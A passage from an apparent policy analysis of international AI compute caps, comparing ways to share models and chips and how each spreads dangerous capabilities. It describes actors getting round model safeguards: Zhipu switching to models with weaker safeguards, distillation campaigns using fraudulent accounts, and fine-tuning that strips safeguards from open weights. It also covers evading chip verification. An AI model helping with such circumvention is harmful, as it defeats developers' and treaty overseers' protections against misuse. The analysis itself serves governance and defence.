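| 7.5 | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

The value of f would depend mostly on the cap. A yearly final run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP already exceeds the strictest ceiling, so there the treaty is what limits the state, and a bigger allotment would not help. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, f is about 30%, and the wait at g = 3 is roughly a year. Under 10^27 FLOP, f is 0.3%, and the wait is more than five years. *A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed. A cluster at its limit of about 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so licensed developers would in practice stay well below the ceiling, and the state would have a smaller gap to close.

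### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly gain from better methods is a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use to argue for their research ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) illustrates it with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 two years later. The paper adds a yearly gain of about 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware. A state allotted a sum of money gets both gains, 3.9-fold a year together, and at f = 1% would catch up in 3.4 years. A state allotted a fixed number of H100-equivalents gets only the gain from better methods.

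More recently, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and arrived at a similar central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a very wide range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate, 3.2-fold, is based on how quickly the compute needed to answer graduate-level science questions at a fixed score has fallen, after allowing for better hardware. That is a gain in inference. The other three estimates concern training, so they matter more to a state deciding what it can train. Tadepalli notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude and that the data come from past AI development. If AI is now speeding up the search for better methods, g could already be higher.

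*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides more relevant evidence for a state with a fixed compute allotment. It places models on a common capability scale and estimates how fast scores rise when training compute stays about the same. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of around 0.4.

Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model falls 13-fold a year. That figure isn't comparable with the ones above, because cheaper chips, price cuts and developers' decisions to spend more on training small models that are cheap to run all lower that cost without making training more efficient. Putting 13 into the formula would shorten the calculated wait at f = 1% from 4.2 years to 1.8, and a government that relied on that estimate would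 wait much longer than it had planned.

The value of g may also not be the same for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on the scale of training. It estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.25-fold a year, but at 10^16 FLOP the ten-year gain may have been only 20-fold. The 20-fold figure doesn't apply directly to an allotment that supports 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, which is far larger. Still, if future improvements also work best in the largest runs, licensed developers would gain more from them than a state with 1% of the cap.

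The same work attributes 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A new state programme would start with both. Its further progress would depend on discoveries whose timing nobody can plan, which the formula's smooth curve does not show.

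### A moving frontier and a research ban

Matching today's frontier in four years is worth less if the frontier has moved by then. Licensed developers can use the same improved methods with a hundred times the compute, so a state at f = 1% and g = 3 stays 4.2 years behind as long as the cap and the allotment stay the same size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is sceptical that copying favours the followers. Developers with a lot of compute also read the academic literature and copy from open models, and researchers move in both directions. If developers keep their methods secret, the delay before a state learns of them adds to the 4.2 years.

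The gap can close if the treaty body lowers the cap to hold capabilities steady. If efficiency triples each year, the treaty body would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year. After 4.2 years the cap would equal the state's allotment, 1% of the original cap, and the state could train anything a licensed developer could. This works only if the body leaves the allotment unchanged as it lowers the cap, so the guarantee would have to include that condition.

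Scher and colleagues would rather stop the improvement, so their treaty bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. They argue that without such a ban, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. If a ban held g down to 1.2, the wait at f = 1% would be 25 years. Under a perfect ban, the wait would never end.

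How much this matters again depends on the ceiling. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, a state with 1,500 chips could complete a training run at the ceiling in about four months, including experiments, and would have little left to catch up with except models that predate the treaty. But if a treaty combined a research ban with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a state's first allotment would roughly fix its position relative to other states. It would have to negotiate for a larger share at the outset, because better methods could no longer make up for having less compute.

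## Arrangements between API access and a state's own chips

A state has options between querying a foreign developer's API and training its own model from scratch. It could have a licensed model fine-tuned on its own files, keep a copy in a government building, or run one on a server that hides the weights from the server's owner. Companies already sell such arrangements to businesses and government agencies, but a treaty would have to turn the commercial terms into rights.

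### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the idea behind most of these products. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, but a developer can provide only the tool by keeping the weights and answering requests.

Shevlane argues that partial publication doesn't work as a compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't get anything out of it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Publication is also irreversible, and whoever receives the files can pass them on.

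Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what, for example by vetting customers or filtering requests. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from disabling the use controls by retraining the model, or from building a copy without them. Shevlane thought both sets were much easier to enforce in the cloud, and called enforcement on a user's own hardware "an uphill struggle". One technique he listed for users' own hardware was a model that performs well only when given a secret key, which trusted hardware could store, and Google now sells something similar.

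One objection to these arrangements is that they concentrate power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets each user do what they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. His point about publication is fair, but outside rule-setting helps a small state only if that state has a vote on the rules, and Scher and colleagues' Executive Council would not give it one at first.

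### Ten arrangements compared

The table lists the arrangements roughly in order of increasing control for the recipient. The provider is the developer in the first eight rows and a cloud company in the last two.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the recipient can change | Who can see the data | How the provider can stop it | What an inspector of the cap must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
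| Application | developer | settings and instructions | developer | close the accounts | the developer's own sites |
| API | developer | the software around the model | developer | revoke the access keys | the developer's own sites |
| Fine-tuning through an API | developer, including the tuned version | the model's behaviour, through approved examples | developer, including the examples | refuse new jobs, retire the base model | how much training each job added |
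| Reserved capacity on the recipient's soil, run by the provider | developer, on machines in the recipient's country | as with an API, plus who goes first | developer | revoke access, withdraw its staff | a declared site there, and that its chips do no secret training |
| Disconnected installation | the recipient's site | the software around the model, the network, the timing of updates | recipient | withhold updates, repairs and licence renewals | the chips and their use, in person |
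| Encrypted weights on attested hardware | the recipient's site, in a form it cannot read | the software around the model | recipient, if the hardware works as promised | stop approving the machine | where the machines are, and the signed reports of what they run |
| Weights in third-party custody | custodian | whatever the custody contract allows | whoever runs the model | instruct the custodian, if the contract allows it | the number of copies and the record of releases |
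| Open weights on the recipient's chips | recipient, and anyone else | everything, within the limit on further training | recipient | it can't, except for future versions | the chips, and any further training |
| Managed cloud training | cloud company, on the recipient's behalf | the data, and the design within a menu | cloud company, unless encrypted | close the account | job records, added up across cloud companies |
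| Bare cloud machines | recipient, on rented machines | everything except the hardware | cloud company, unless encrypted | switch off the machines | who the customer is, and whether the pattern of use looks like training |

The order is rough because arrangements that give a state more control over the model don't always give it more control over the machines. A state that trains on rented machines can design its model as it likes, within the cap, but the owner can turn the machines off. A disconnected installation is safer from interruption than an attested server, even though Google supplies the hardware for its disconnected product, while the state buys its own hardware for an attested server.

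The US military uses several of these arrangements. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the chatbot as an application on a platform with 3 million military and civilian users. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work at the department, formerly the Department of Defense. OpenAI runs and updates the filters that check for forbidden uses, has security-cleared engineers working alongside the government, and can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. It won't put models on devices in the field. A foreign government that asked for the same service on its own soil would be unlikely to get looser conditions.

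The host state would also take on treaty duties for machines it doesn't control. Scher and colleagues' rules on clusters bind the state where the machines are located, so the host state would have to answer for an illegal training job that a provider ran in a reserved data centre.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Suppose the pensions ministry wants a model that handles disputed claims the way its best officials do:

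1. The ministry collects 5,000 past cases, each with the question and a good answer, and uploads them.
2. It creates a job and names the model to start from. The commands in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* also let a customer pause, resume or cancel a job and follow its progress.
3. The developer's machines train the model on the cases. The changed weights stay with the developer.
4. The ministry gets a name for the tuned model and sends requests to it through the API as before.

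Such a job takes very little compute. At 2,000 tokens a case and three passes through the data, the model processes 30 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the training formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^7, or 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a day's work for one H100. About 550 such jobs would reach Scher and colleagues' approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A treaty would still have to specify whether customers' jobs count towards the base model's total. If they do, a developer that has used its whole 10^24 FLOP on the original training run has no allowance left for them.

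At the end the ministry owns its 5,000 cases and very little else, and the provider can quickly withdraw the rest. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of what it is withdrawing, the company closed self-service fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, and it set that date at 23 October 2026 for tuned versions of GPT-4. The recommended replacement, GPT-5.5, doesn't include any of the customer's training.

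Fine-tuning also lagged behind OpenAI's main models. One customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that training on examples was available only for variants of GPT-4.1. Two different models might therefore be needed to meet guarantees of "the most capable model" and "a model we can tune", so the treaty text should say whether a single model must meet both.

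OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Some customers may be able to rent dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. They currently have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team, but a treaty could guarantee the option for tuned models that a public service depends on.

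### A disconnected installation

A disconnected, or air-gapped, installation has no link to the developer at all. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* sets out how the company's version arrives:

1. Google surveys the site to see whether it has the space, power and cooling.
2. Google designs the system, and a hardware company ships finished racks to the site.
3. Someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access and carries it in on a portable drive.
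4. Staff compute a checksum, a short string derived from the files, and compare it with the expected one. If anyone has altered the files on the way, the two don't match.
5. The system then runs without contacting Google.

Google made its Gemini models generally available in this form in August 2025, with logs that let customers audit how the models are used, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The release included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter 2.5 Flash. One early foreign user was Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency. SC Media quotes an agency official as saying that the product let the agency work with AI while following its strict rules on where data may be stored.

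OpenAI has placed a model on a government computer too. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for use by the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to a passage van der Weij quotes from Keating's (2026) *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security.

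A copy of a model on a disconnected machine would appeal to a state worried about being cut off, because it would keep working after the developer withdrew the model from its API. OpenAI will retire o3 from its public API on 11 December 2026, for example, but that would not disable such a copy. However, each new version would need another delivery, which the developer or its government could refuse, leaving the state with a working model that slowly falls behind. Under a strict cap, it might fall behind slowly enough for the arrangement to be worthwhile.

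The developer gives up more control here than in the cloud. It can't watch for misuse while the system runs, which Shevlane considered a limitation of all local deployment, and it has to trust the customer's guards. OpenAI extended that trust to Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory of its own government, but few foreign ministries would get the same. Each new site is also another place where the weights could be stolen.

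A treaty inspector also cannot see what the machine is doing between visits. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each with a processor of the H100's generation. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed ceiling for training, in under twelve days. A site of that size could therefore switch from running a model to training a new one at that ceiling, and finish between two monthly visits. A state that wanted a large disconnected site would probably have to accept meters on the chips or inspectors who live nearby.

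### Encrypted weights on attested hardware

Confidential computing lets software run on a machine without even the machine's owner being able to read what it is processing. The processor encrypts the relevant part of the memory with keys it does not reveal. Attestation proves which software the processor has loaded. The processor measures the software and signs the result with a key tied to the hardware, and a verifier compares this measurement with the one it expects.

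Google's connected product uses both to put a closed model on a customer's own server. Google Cloud describes the procedure:

1. The customer buys one exact configuration of a Dell server, with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 chips, and gives Google its identification numbers.
2. The customer subscribes to an Intel certification service and gives Google the access keys for it.
3. A Google technician visits to install and configure the software.
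4. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed-off environments within the server, and applications on the local network send it requests.
5. The server keeps up a regular signal, or heartbeat, to Google over the internet. If the signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents this as protecting both the model's weights and the customer's prompts. The ministry's pension claims stay on its own premises, while Google prevents the ministry from copying the model.

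Local hardware would not guarantee continuous access. If a country's undersea cable broke, it would lose the model after half an hour, even with a working server in its capital. Google could produce the same effect by declining to answer the heartbeat. A government that chose local hardware to be independent would therefore need to ask for a much longer interval or a heartbeat that someone other than Google can answer.

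The hardware also limits which models a state can run and how cheaply it can run them. Each deployment is a single server. Its eight chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 560 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and fewer in practice because users' requests also take up memory. By the earlier estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model, one server could handle about 50,000 users, so ten million users would need nearly 200 servers, each installed by a visiting technician. A ministry with 3,000 staff would use only about 6% of one server's capacity. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised the on-premises service with a fixed licence fee per server, so the ministry would pay the same fee as a customer using the full capacity.

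The model also isn't necessarily the best one. Google Cloud's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this product. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced newer models for connected customers, but they were in preview and also came from the lighter Flash line.

Some versions don't use the heartbeat. Cirrascale, a company that hosts AI hardware for others, offers Gemini either connected or fully air-gapped. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* describes the model as vanishing when someone cuts the power. That protects the developer against a customer who takes the machine, but it leaves open who can authorise a restart after an ordinary power failure, which a state should get in writing.

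### One shared model with a host in each country

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar way to share a jointly trained model. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool money for a large cluster and train a frontier model on it. Users in all member states could reach the model through one central API. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, which would fine-tune the model for local purposes and run an API for that country. Running the model in several places could make it faster and more efficient.

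Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. An international AI agency would oversee the transfer and monitor the licensed hosts to prevent copying and fine-tuning that makes the model dangerous. The comparison is weakest on copying. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a host that copies the weights still has the original, so a periodic stocktake would not reveal the copy. The agency would need continuous control over the machines, which in practice would again require encrypted weights and attestation.

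Hosts in Belfield's proposal would get access to a model, and the project could also give them some compute by selling or transferring its old chips to them once it moved to a new generation. Models might grow slowly under a compute cap, so chips one generation old could serve a current model well enough.

However, the offer is only for allies. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and consult the other members, and he thinks including adversaries would create too great a risk of espionage. He leaves it to further research to determine what poorer countries outside the partnership could bargain for. A global cap needs states outside the partnership to join, so its drafters would have to extend licensed hosting to governments that the developer's home country doesn't fully trust, which is where encryption matters most.

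### Whom the recipient has to trust

Among the sellers of these products, Sambi writes that customers need not compromise between innovation and sovereignty, and Cirrascale promises "frontier AI models without the tradeoffs". These claims are partly true. A ministry that runs Gemini in its own building keeps its files at home and avoids the cost of training a model. If the installation is disconnected from outside networks, nobody abroad can shut it down remotely.

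But the ministry can't inspect or retrain the model, and an attested server makes it rely on companies it didn't deal with under a plain API contract. It has to trust Intel and Nvidia to have built processors that keep data confidential, and the verifier to approve the right software. Physical attacks and design flaws limit how well this encryption can protect private data.

To make itself easier to trust, Google now lets customers of its Confidential Space service have Intel check the environment before encryption keys are released (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). This protects customers if Google is careless or dishonest. It would not help a state that is more worried about the US government, because Google, Intel, Nvidia and Dell are all American companies, and the government can give orders to Intel as well as to Google.

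A custodian can hold model weights as insurance against a cut-off only if it is beyond the reach of whoever orders the cut-off, but a developer will want it nearby. Shevlane suggested a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use what. Such a hub could serve as custodian for many small states, but it would also be another institution that could deny access to all of them at once.

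Attestation could reduce the number of inspections needed to enforce a cap. Google's eight-chip server falls below the 16-H100 threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, so a state could place one in each of a hundred ministries without declaring any of them, unless inspectors counted the machines on a government network as one cluster. If someone wiped the servers and linked them on a fast network for training, their 800 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. But the heartbeats would stop at once, alerting Google and any treaty body that received the same signals. The treaty body could therefore leave the servers uninspected for as long as the signals kept coming.

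## How each guarantee can spread dangerous capabilities

An access guarantee puts an existing model, with its developer's safeguards, in front of more users, while a compute guarantee lets more states build models with whatever safeguards they choose. Even with an access guarantee, a user with a valid login can ask the model for help with a cyberattack. A steady heartbeat from an attested server shows that nobody has replaced its software, but not what people ask the model. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of sharing, along with redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. The pillars can conflict, since the same chips or model may serve a hospital and a weapons programme.

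### Misuse by people who have access

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a Russian espionage operation used Anthropic's model Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain attacks that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. It chose the most notable cases and could report only what it caught, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

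Under an access guarantee, every ministry would hold access keys worth stealing. Some governments would also misuse the models themselves. Anthropic's cases of misuse include state propaganda institutions and systems built to monitor dissidents, and Dennis and colleagues list intrusive state surveillance among the dangers of wider access. A treaty would have to settle whether a developer may deny access to a government's police while serving its schools.

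Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and ban abusive accounts. These safeguards sometimes fail, and a reported bypass prompted the American order of June 2026. They also vary between models. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Models trained up to the same cap might be close in ability, in which case one developer's lax safeguards would undo much of the others' work.

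### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can copy much of a model's capability without anyone touching its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them:

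| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals only roughly measure how much capability was transferred. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

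In a joint cybersecurity advisory the same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the detail is hard to follow. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both.

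Beijing rejected the advisory's claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quotes Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, one of seven companies Anthropic accused in September. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. The two sides disagree about permission, motive, and how much of China's progress distillation explains. The dispute over permission matters little for proliferation, because distillation spreads the capability whether or not it was permitted.

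A compute cap would do little to stop this copying. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them once would take about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 32 hours on the 1,500-chip allotment at 40% utilisation. That is within Scher and colleagues' limit for further training of older models, but above the threshold at which inspectors must approve the training. The applicant would have to report its training data, so an honest application would reveal the copying.

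A distilled copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks. If it holds, a filter that blocks only questions about pathogens would be weak protection against distillation.

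An access guarantee could make distillation much harder to spot. The ten million users in the earlier example, each with 20,000 tokens a day, could make 100 million such exchanges daily. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, which would be nearly 3% of that country's traffic. The US agencies tell developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A ministry's first week with the service could show the same signs. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected health ministry would get worse answers without knowing it, so a guarantee should require the developer to notify the state before doing this.

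Verifying users would also help the developer. The campaigns relied on false identities, and Malta's digital identity check would stop most of those. The developer could also hold a government responsible. But the developer would gain little if it kept selling to unverified customers through other channels.

Restricting release seems to work better than catching distillers afterwards. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A promise of prompt access to the best model works against such restrictions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

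### Theft of weights

Belfield's licensed hosts, one in each member state, would each have a copy of the weights to guard, and a theft from any one of them would be enough to spread dangerous capabilities. If every site had a 1% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of fifty sites lost them would be 39%. The 1% is only an illustration, and real sites would differ.

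National hosts may not be well defended. The Russian operation described in Anthropic's report took control of the central account server of a North African government's technology authority, which is the kind of agency that might well host a national model, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. In another case, extortionists stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or half that at 8 bits, so size alone wouldn't protect them. These thieves took databases rather than model weights, and a careful host could limit how much data leaves its data center. Encrypting the weights and running them on attested hardware would protect them better, because a thief who copied the files could not read them.

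### Training and modifying models on an allotment

A state that trains its own model decides which requests the model refuses and how much to test it. The state may lack people who know how to test for dangerous abilities.

It can also start from an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that users can remove the safeguards from such models and share the altered versions. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so the pensions ministry could make its model less safe without intending to. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, releases open-weight models itself, so its acknowledgement of these risks is stronger evidence than a closed developer's would be.

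Removing safeguards takes very little compute. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example needed less than a day on one H100, which no proposed cap would restrict. Running the largest models takes far more hardware, so Tse and colleagues think the danger from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A compute guarantee would create more of these actors, since an allotment of 1,500 chips could serve an unfiltered model to millions of people.

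### Diverted and pooled chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Many may belong to small lawful owners, so the figure isn't a count of smuggled chips, but it gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 reach 10^24 in the same time.

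Chips supplied under a guarantee would start out registered, so the more likely problem is gradual diversion in small numbers. Suppose a hundred states each receive 1,500 chips and report 2% of them as broken, when someone has actually sold them to a single buyer. That buyer would have 3,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. This is a good reason for Scher and colleagues' rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, even if the rule inconveniences honest states. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or their verification, and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

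States could also combine their allotments openly. Ten of them would have 15,000 chips and could reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days, a run that would take one state more than six months. This may be desirable if the run stays within the ceiling, and Dennis and colleagues suggest shared pools of compute. But several countries could also secretly divide a run among themselves, with each reporting only a small job. Slow connections between sites make such a run inefficient, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less bandwidth to make it easier. Inspectors would have to add up related jobs across borders.

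Better training methods make every allotment more dangerous over time. If efficiency triples annually, the catch-up formula implies that a state can reach a capability that today takes thirty times the compute of its yearly training run in about three years. The treaty body can lower the ceiling, but the chips stay where they are, and the smaller runs it then forbids are harder to detect.

### What can be taken back

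A provider can suspend an account in seconds, but this stops a known customer much better than a fraudster, who can switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly shifted to a second pool. Alibaba also kept the answers it had already collected, and would keep any model trained on them.

A compute guarantee is only partly reversible. Inspectors can remove chips or cut their power, but the state may already have copied the finished model to a drive. Nobody can recall released weights either. A provider can withdraw API access, so a treaty could begin with that and add weights or chips as trust grew. For the states that receive API access, however, the risk of losing it is the main drawback.

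### The danger of too few developers

If a hundred governments used models from two or three licensed developers, a hidden flaw in one model could disrupt courts, clinics and tax offices in dozens of countries on the same day. A developer, or the government that controls it, could also abuse its power over all the governments that rely on its models. Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power as a benefit of open weights, and say that open weights reduce dependence on single points of failure.

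In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures by their risks. A single American national project scores low on misuse by rogue actors but high on "bad lock-in", meaning that harmful values or a stable authoritarian regime become permanent. Continued private development with little regulation scores high on misuse and medium on lock-in. A coordinated global halt, which they favour, scores low on misuse but still medium on lock-in. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate the conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding lock-in, since restricting access to dangerous capabilities also determines who still has them.

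The argument is stronger against abuse than against accidental failure. If a licensed model has a flaw, its developer can fix it for everyone at once. Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open model must each choose to install the update. Popular open models also spread flaws widely. A state could guard against an outage fairly cheaply by signing up with two developers and keeping chips to run an open-weight model in an emergency. Neither these measures nor a national model trained on 1% of the cap would help much against a government that used far better models for military or political ends. Protection against that has to come from limits on the licensed developers, including inspections by states that do not host them.

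### Conditions on an allotment

The treaty could attach conditions to the chips before delivery because they would be new and registered. The table lists the main conditions and how many of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals include each. The maturity ratings are rough.

| Condition | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Proposals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of compute use | chip time the state can't explain | false reports | 5 of 8 | possible now |
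| Rerunning part of a declared training run | a run that differs from its description | runs nobody declared | 3 of 8 | methods proposed, details unfinished |
| Register of chip locations | missing chips, when inspectors visit | what the chips are doing | 7 of 8 | possible now |
| Power and network measurements outside the chip | patterns typical of training | small or disguised jobs | 4 of 8 | coverage uncertain |
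| Limits on the links between chips | large training runs | fine-tuning, and training that needs little bandwidth | 5 of 8 | needs hardware work |
| Inspectors on site | most violations, if they stay | activity between visits | 7 of 8 | possible now, but expensive |

To check a training run, inspectors take two copies of the model saved at different moments, repeat the training from the earlier copy and compare the result with the later one. If the state trained on other data, the two don't match.

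Remote location checks could supplement the register between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that the chip can answer only with its secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would reveal a chip sent to another continent, but often not one driven across the nearest border. Many older chips lack the security features these checks need, which is a problem for any plan to hand down used hardware.

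For cloud hours, Dennis and colleagues suggest that the provider classify customers' jobs to confirm that nobody is training a high-risk model. In January 2025 they thought controls built into the chips still needed substantial research. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that even the more tractable parts of verification had proposed solutions but no finished ones. But they are confident about chips inside monitored facilities, because inspectors can switch everything off as a last resort. That is reassuring technically, but a shutdown could disrupt hospitals in a state that had planned them around those chips.

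Dennis and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that requiring a state to accept outside monitoring in order to receive compute undermines the self-determination that the sharing was meant to promote. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but left a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis but acknowledge that it may cause verification to fail before technical problems do.

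The objection is stronger against some conditions than others. A location check still lets the state train any model the cap allows. A limit on the links between chips would restrict large training runs, which need fast connections among many chips, while running a finished model needs them only within a small group. The state could then use its chips for little besides inference, and might be better off asking for licensed weights. Reporting and inspection are easier to justify if licensed developers face them too, as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft. But the inspectors who approve large runs would still be American and Chinese, so recipient states would have less control even under the same rules. Adding inspectors from those states would answer part of the objection without weakening the checks.

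### More developers at the frontier

Compute guarantees might also make developers less careful. Dennis and colleagues report a concern among researchers that, as more developers compete at the frontier, each could feel pressure to cut safety testing to avoid losing customers to less cautious rivals. The same could happen between states.

A cap would remove one form of this competition, since developers couldn't get ahead by training with more compute than the cap allows. They could still compete on methods, data, post-training and speed of release, and one that skipped a month of tests could still release a month sooner. Scher and colleagues' research ban would limit competition on methods, but not on speed of release.

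How many developers a compute guarantee would add depends on the height of the ceiling. At 10^24 FLOP, a state with 1,500 chips can train a model at the ceiling in about four months, including experiments, so the guarantee could create dozens of new frontier developers. Each of their models would use less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did, and if the cap works as intended, an untested one should do limited harm. At 10^27 FLOP, untested models could be far more dangerous, but the same state's yearly run would use only 0.3% of the compute allowed, which would give leading developers little reason to cut their testing. The argument is therefore strongest at intermediate ceilings, around 10^25 FLOP, where a national run reaches about 30% of the ceiling and a few states that pooled their allotments could match the leaders.

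An access guarantee creates no new developers, but it could make the existing ones compete harder. If a treaty required a hundred states to choose among three suppliers, each supplier would have a strong reason to release its next model before the contracts came up for renewal.

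## Who can withdraw models or chips, and how fast

Competition between suppliers protects a state if one of them raises its prices. It gives no protection if all of them answer to a government that orders them to stop. Leicht distinguishes three levels of risk for a state that imports AI, and argues that a government should be clear about which one a policy addresses:

- Rising prices. The supplier charges more each year or stops including its best model, like any slightly troublesome software company. A customer that can easily switch to another supplier has a good defence.
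- Throttled supply. Here Leicht's comparison is with OPEC, the group of oil exporters. The chips that serve one customer can serve another, so a supplier can restrict deliveries to keep prices up or to favour users at home. It can also plead a technical shortage that no contract covers.
- An outright cut-off. Leicht calls this a nuclear option, because it would damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. No importer can rule it out entirely, since an economy that ran only on its own models and chips would be ruinously expensive.

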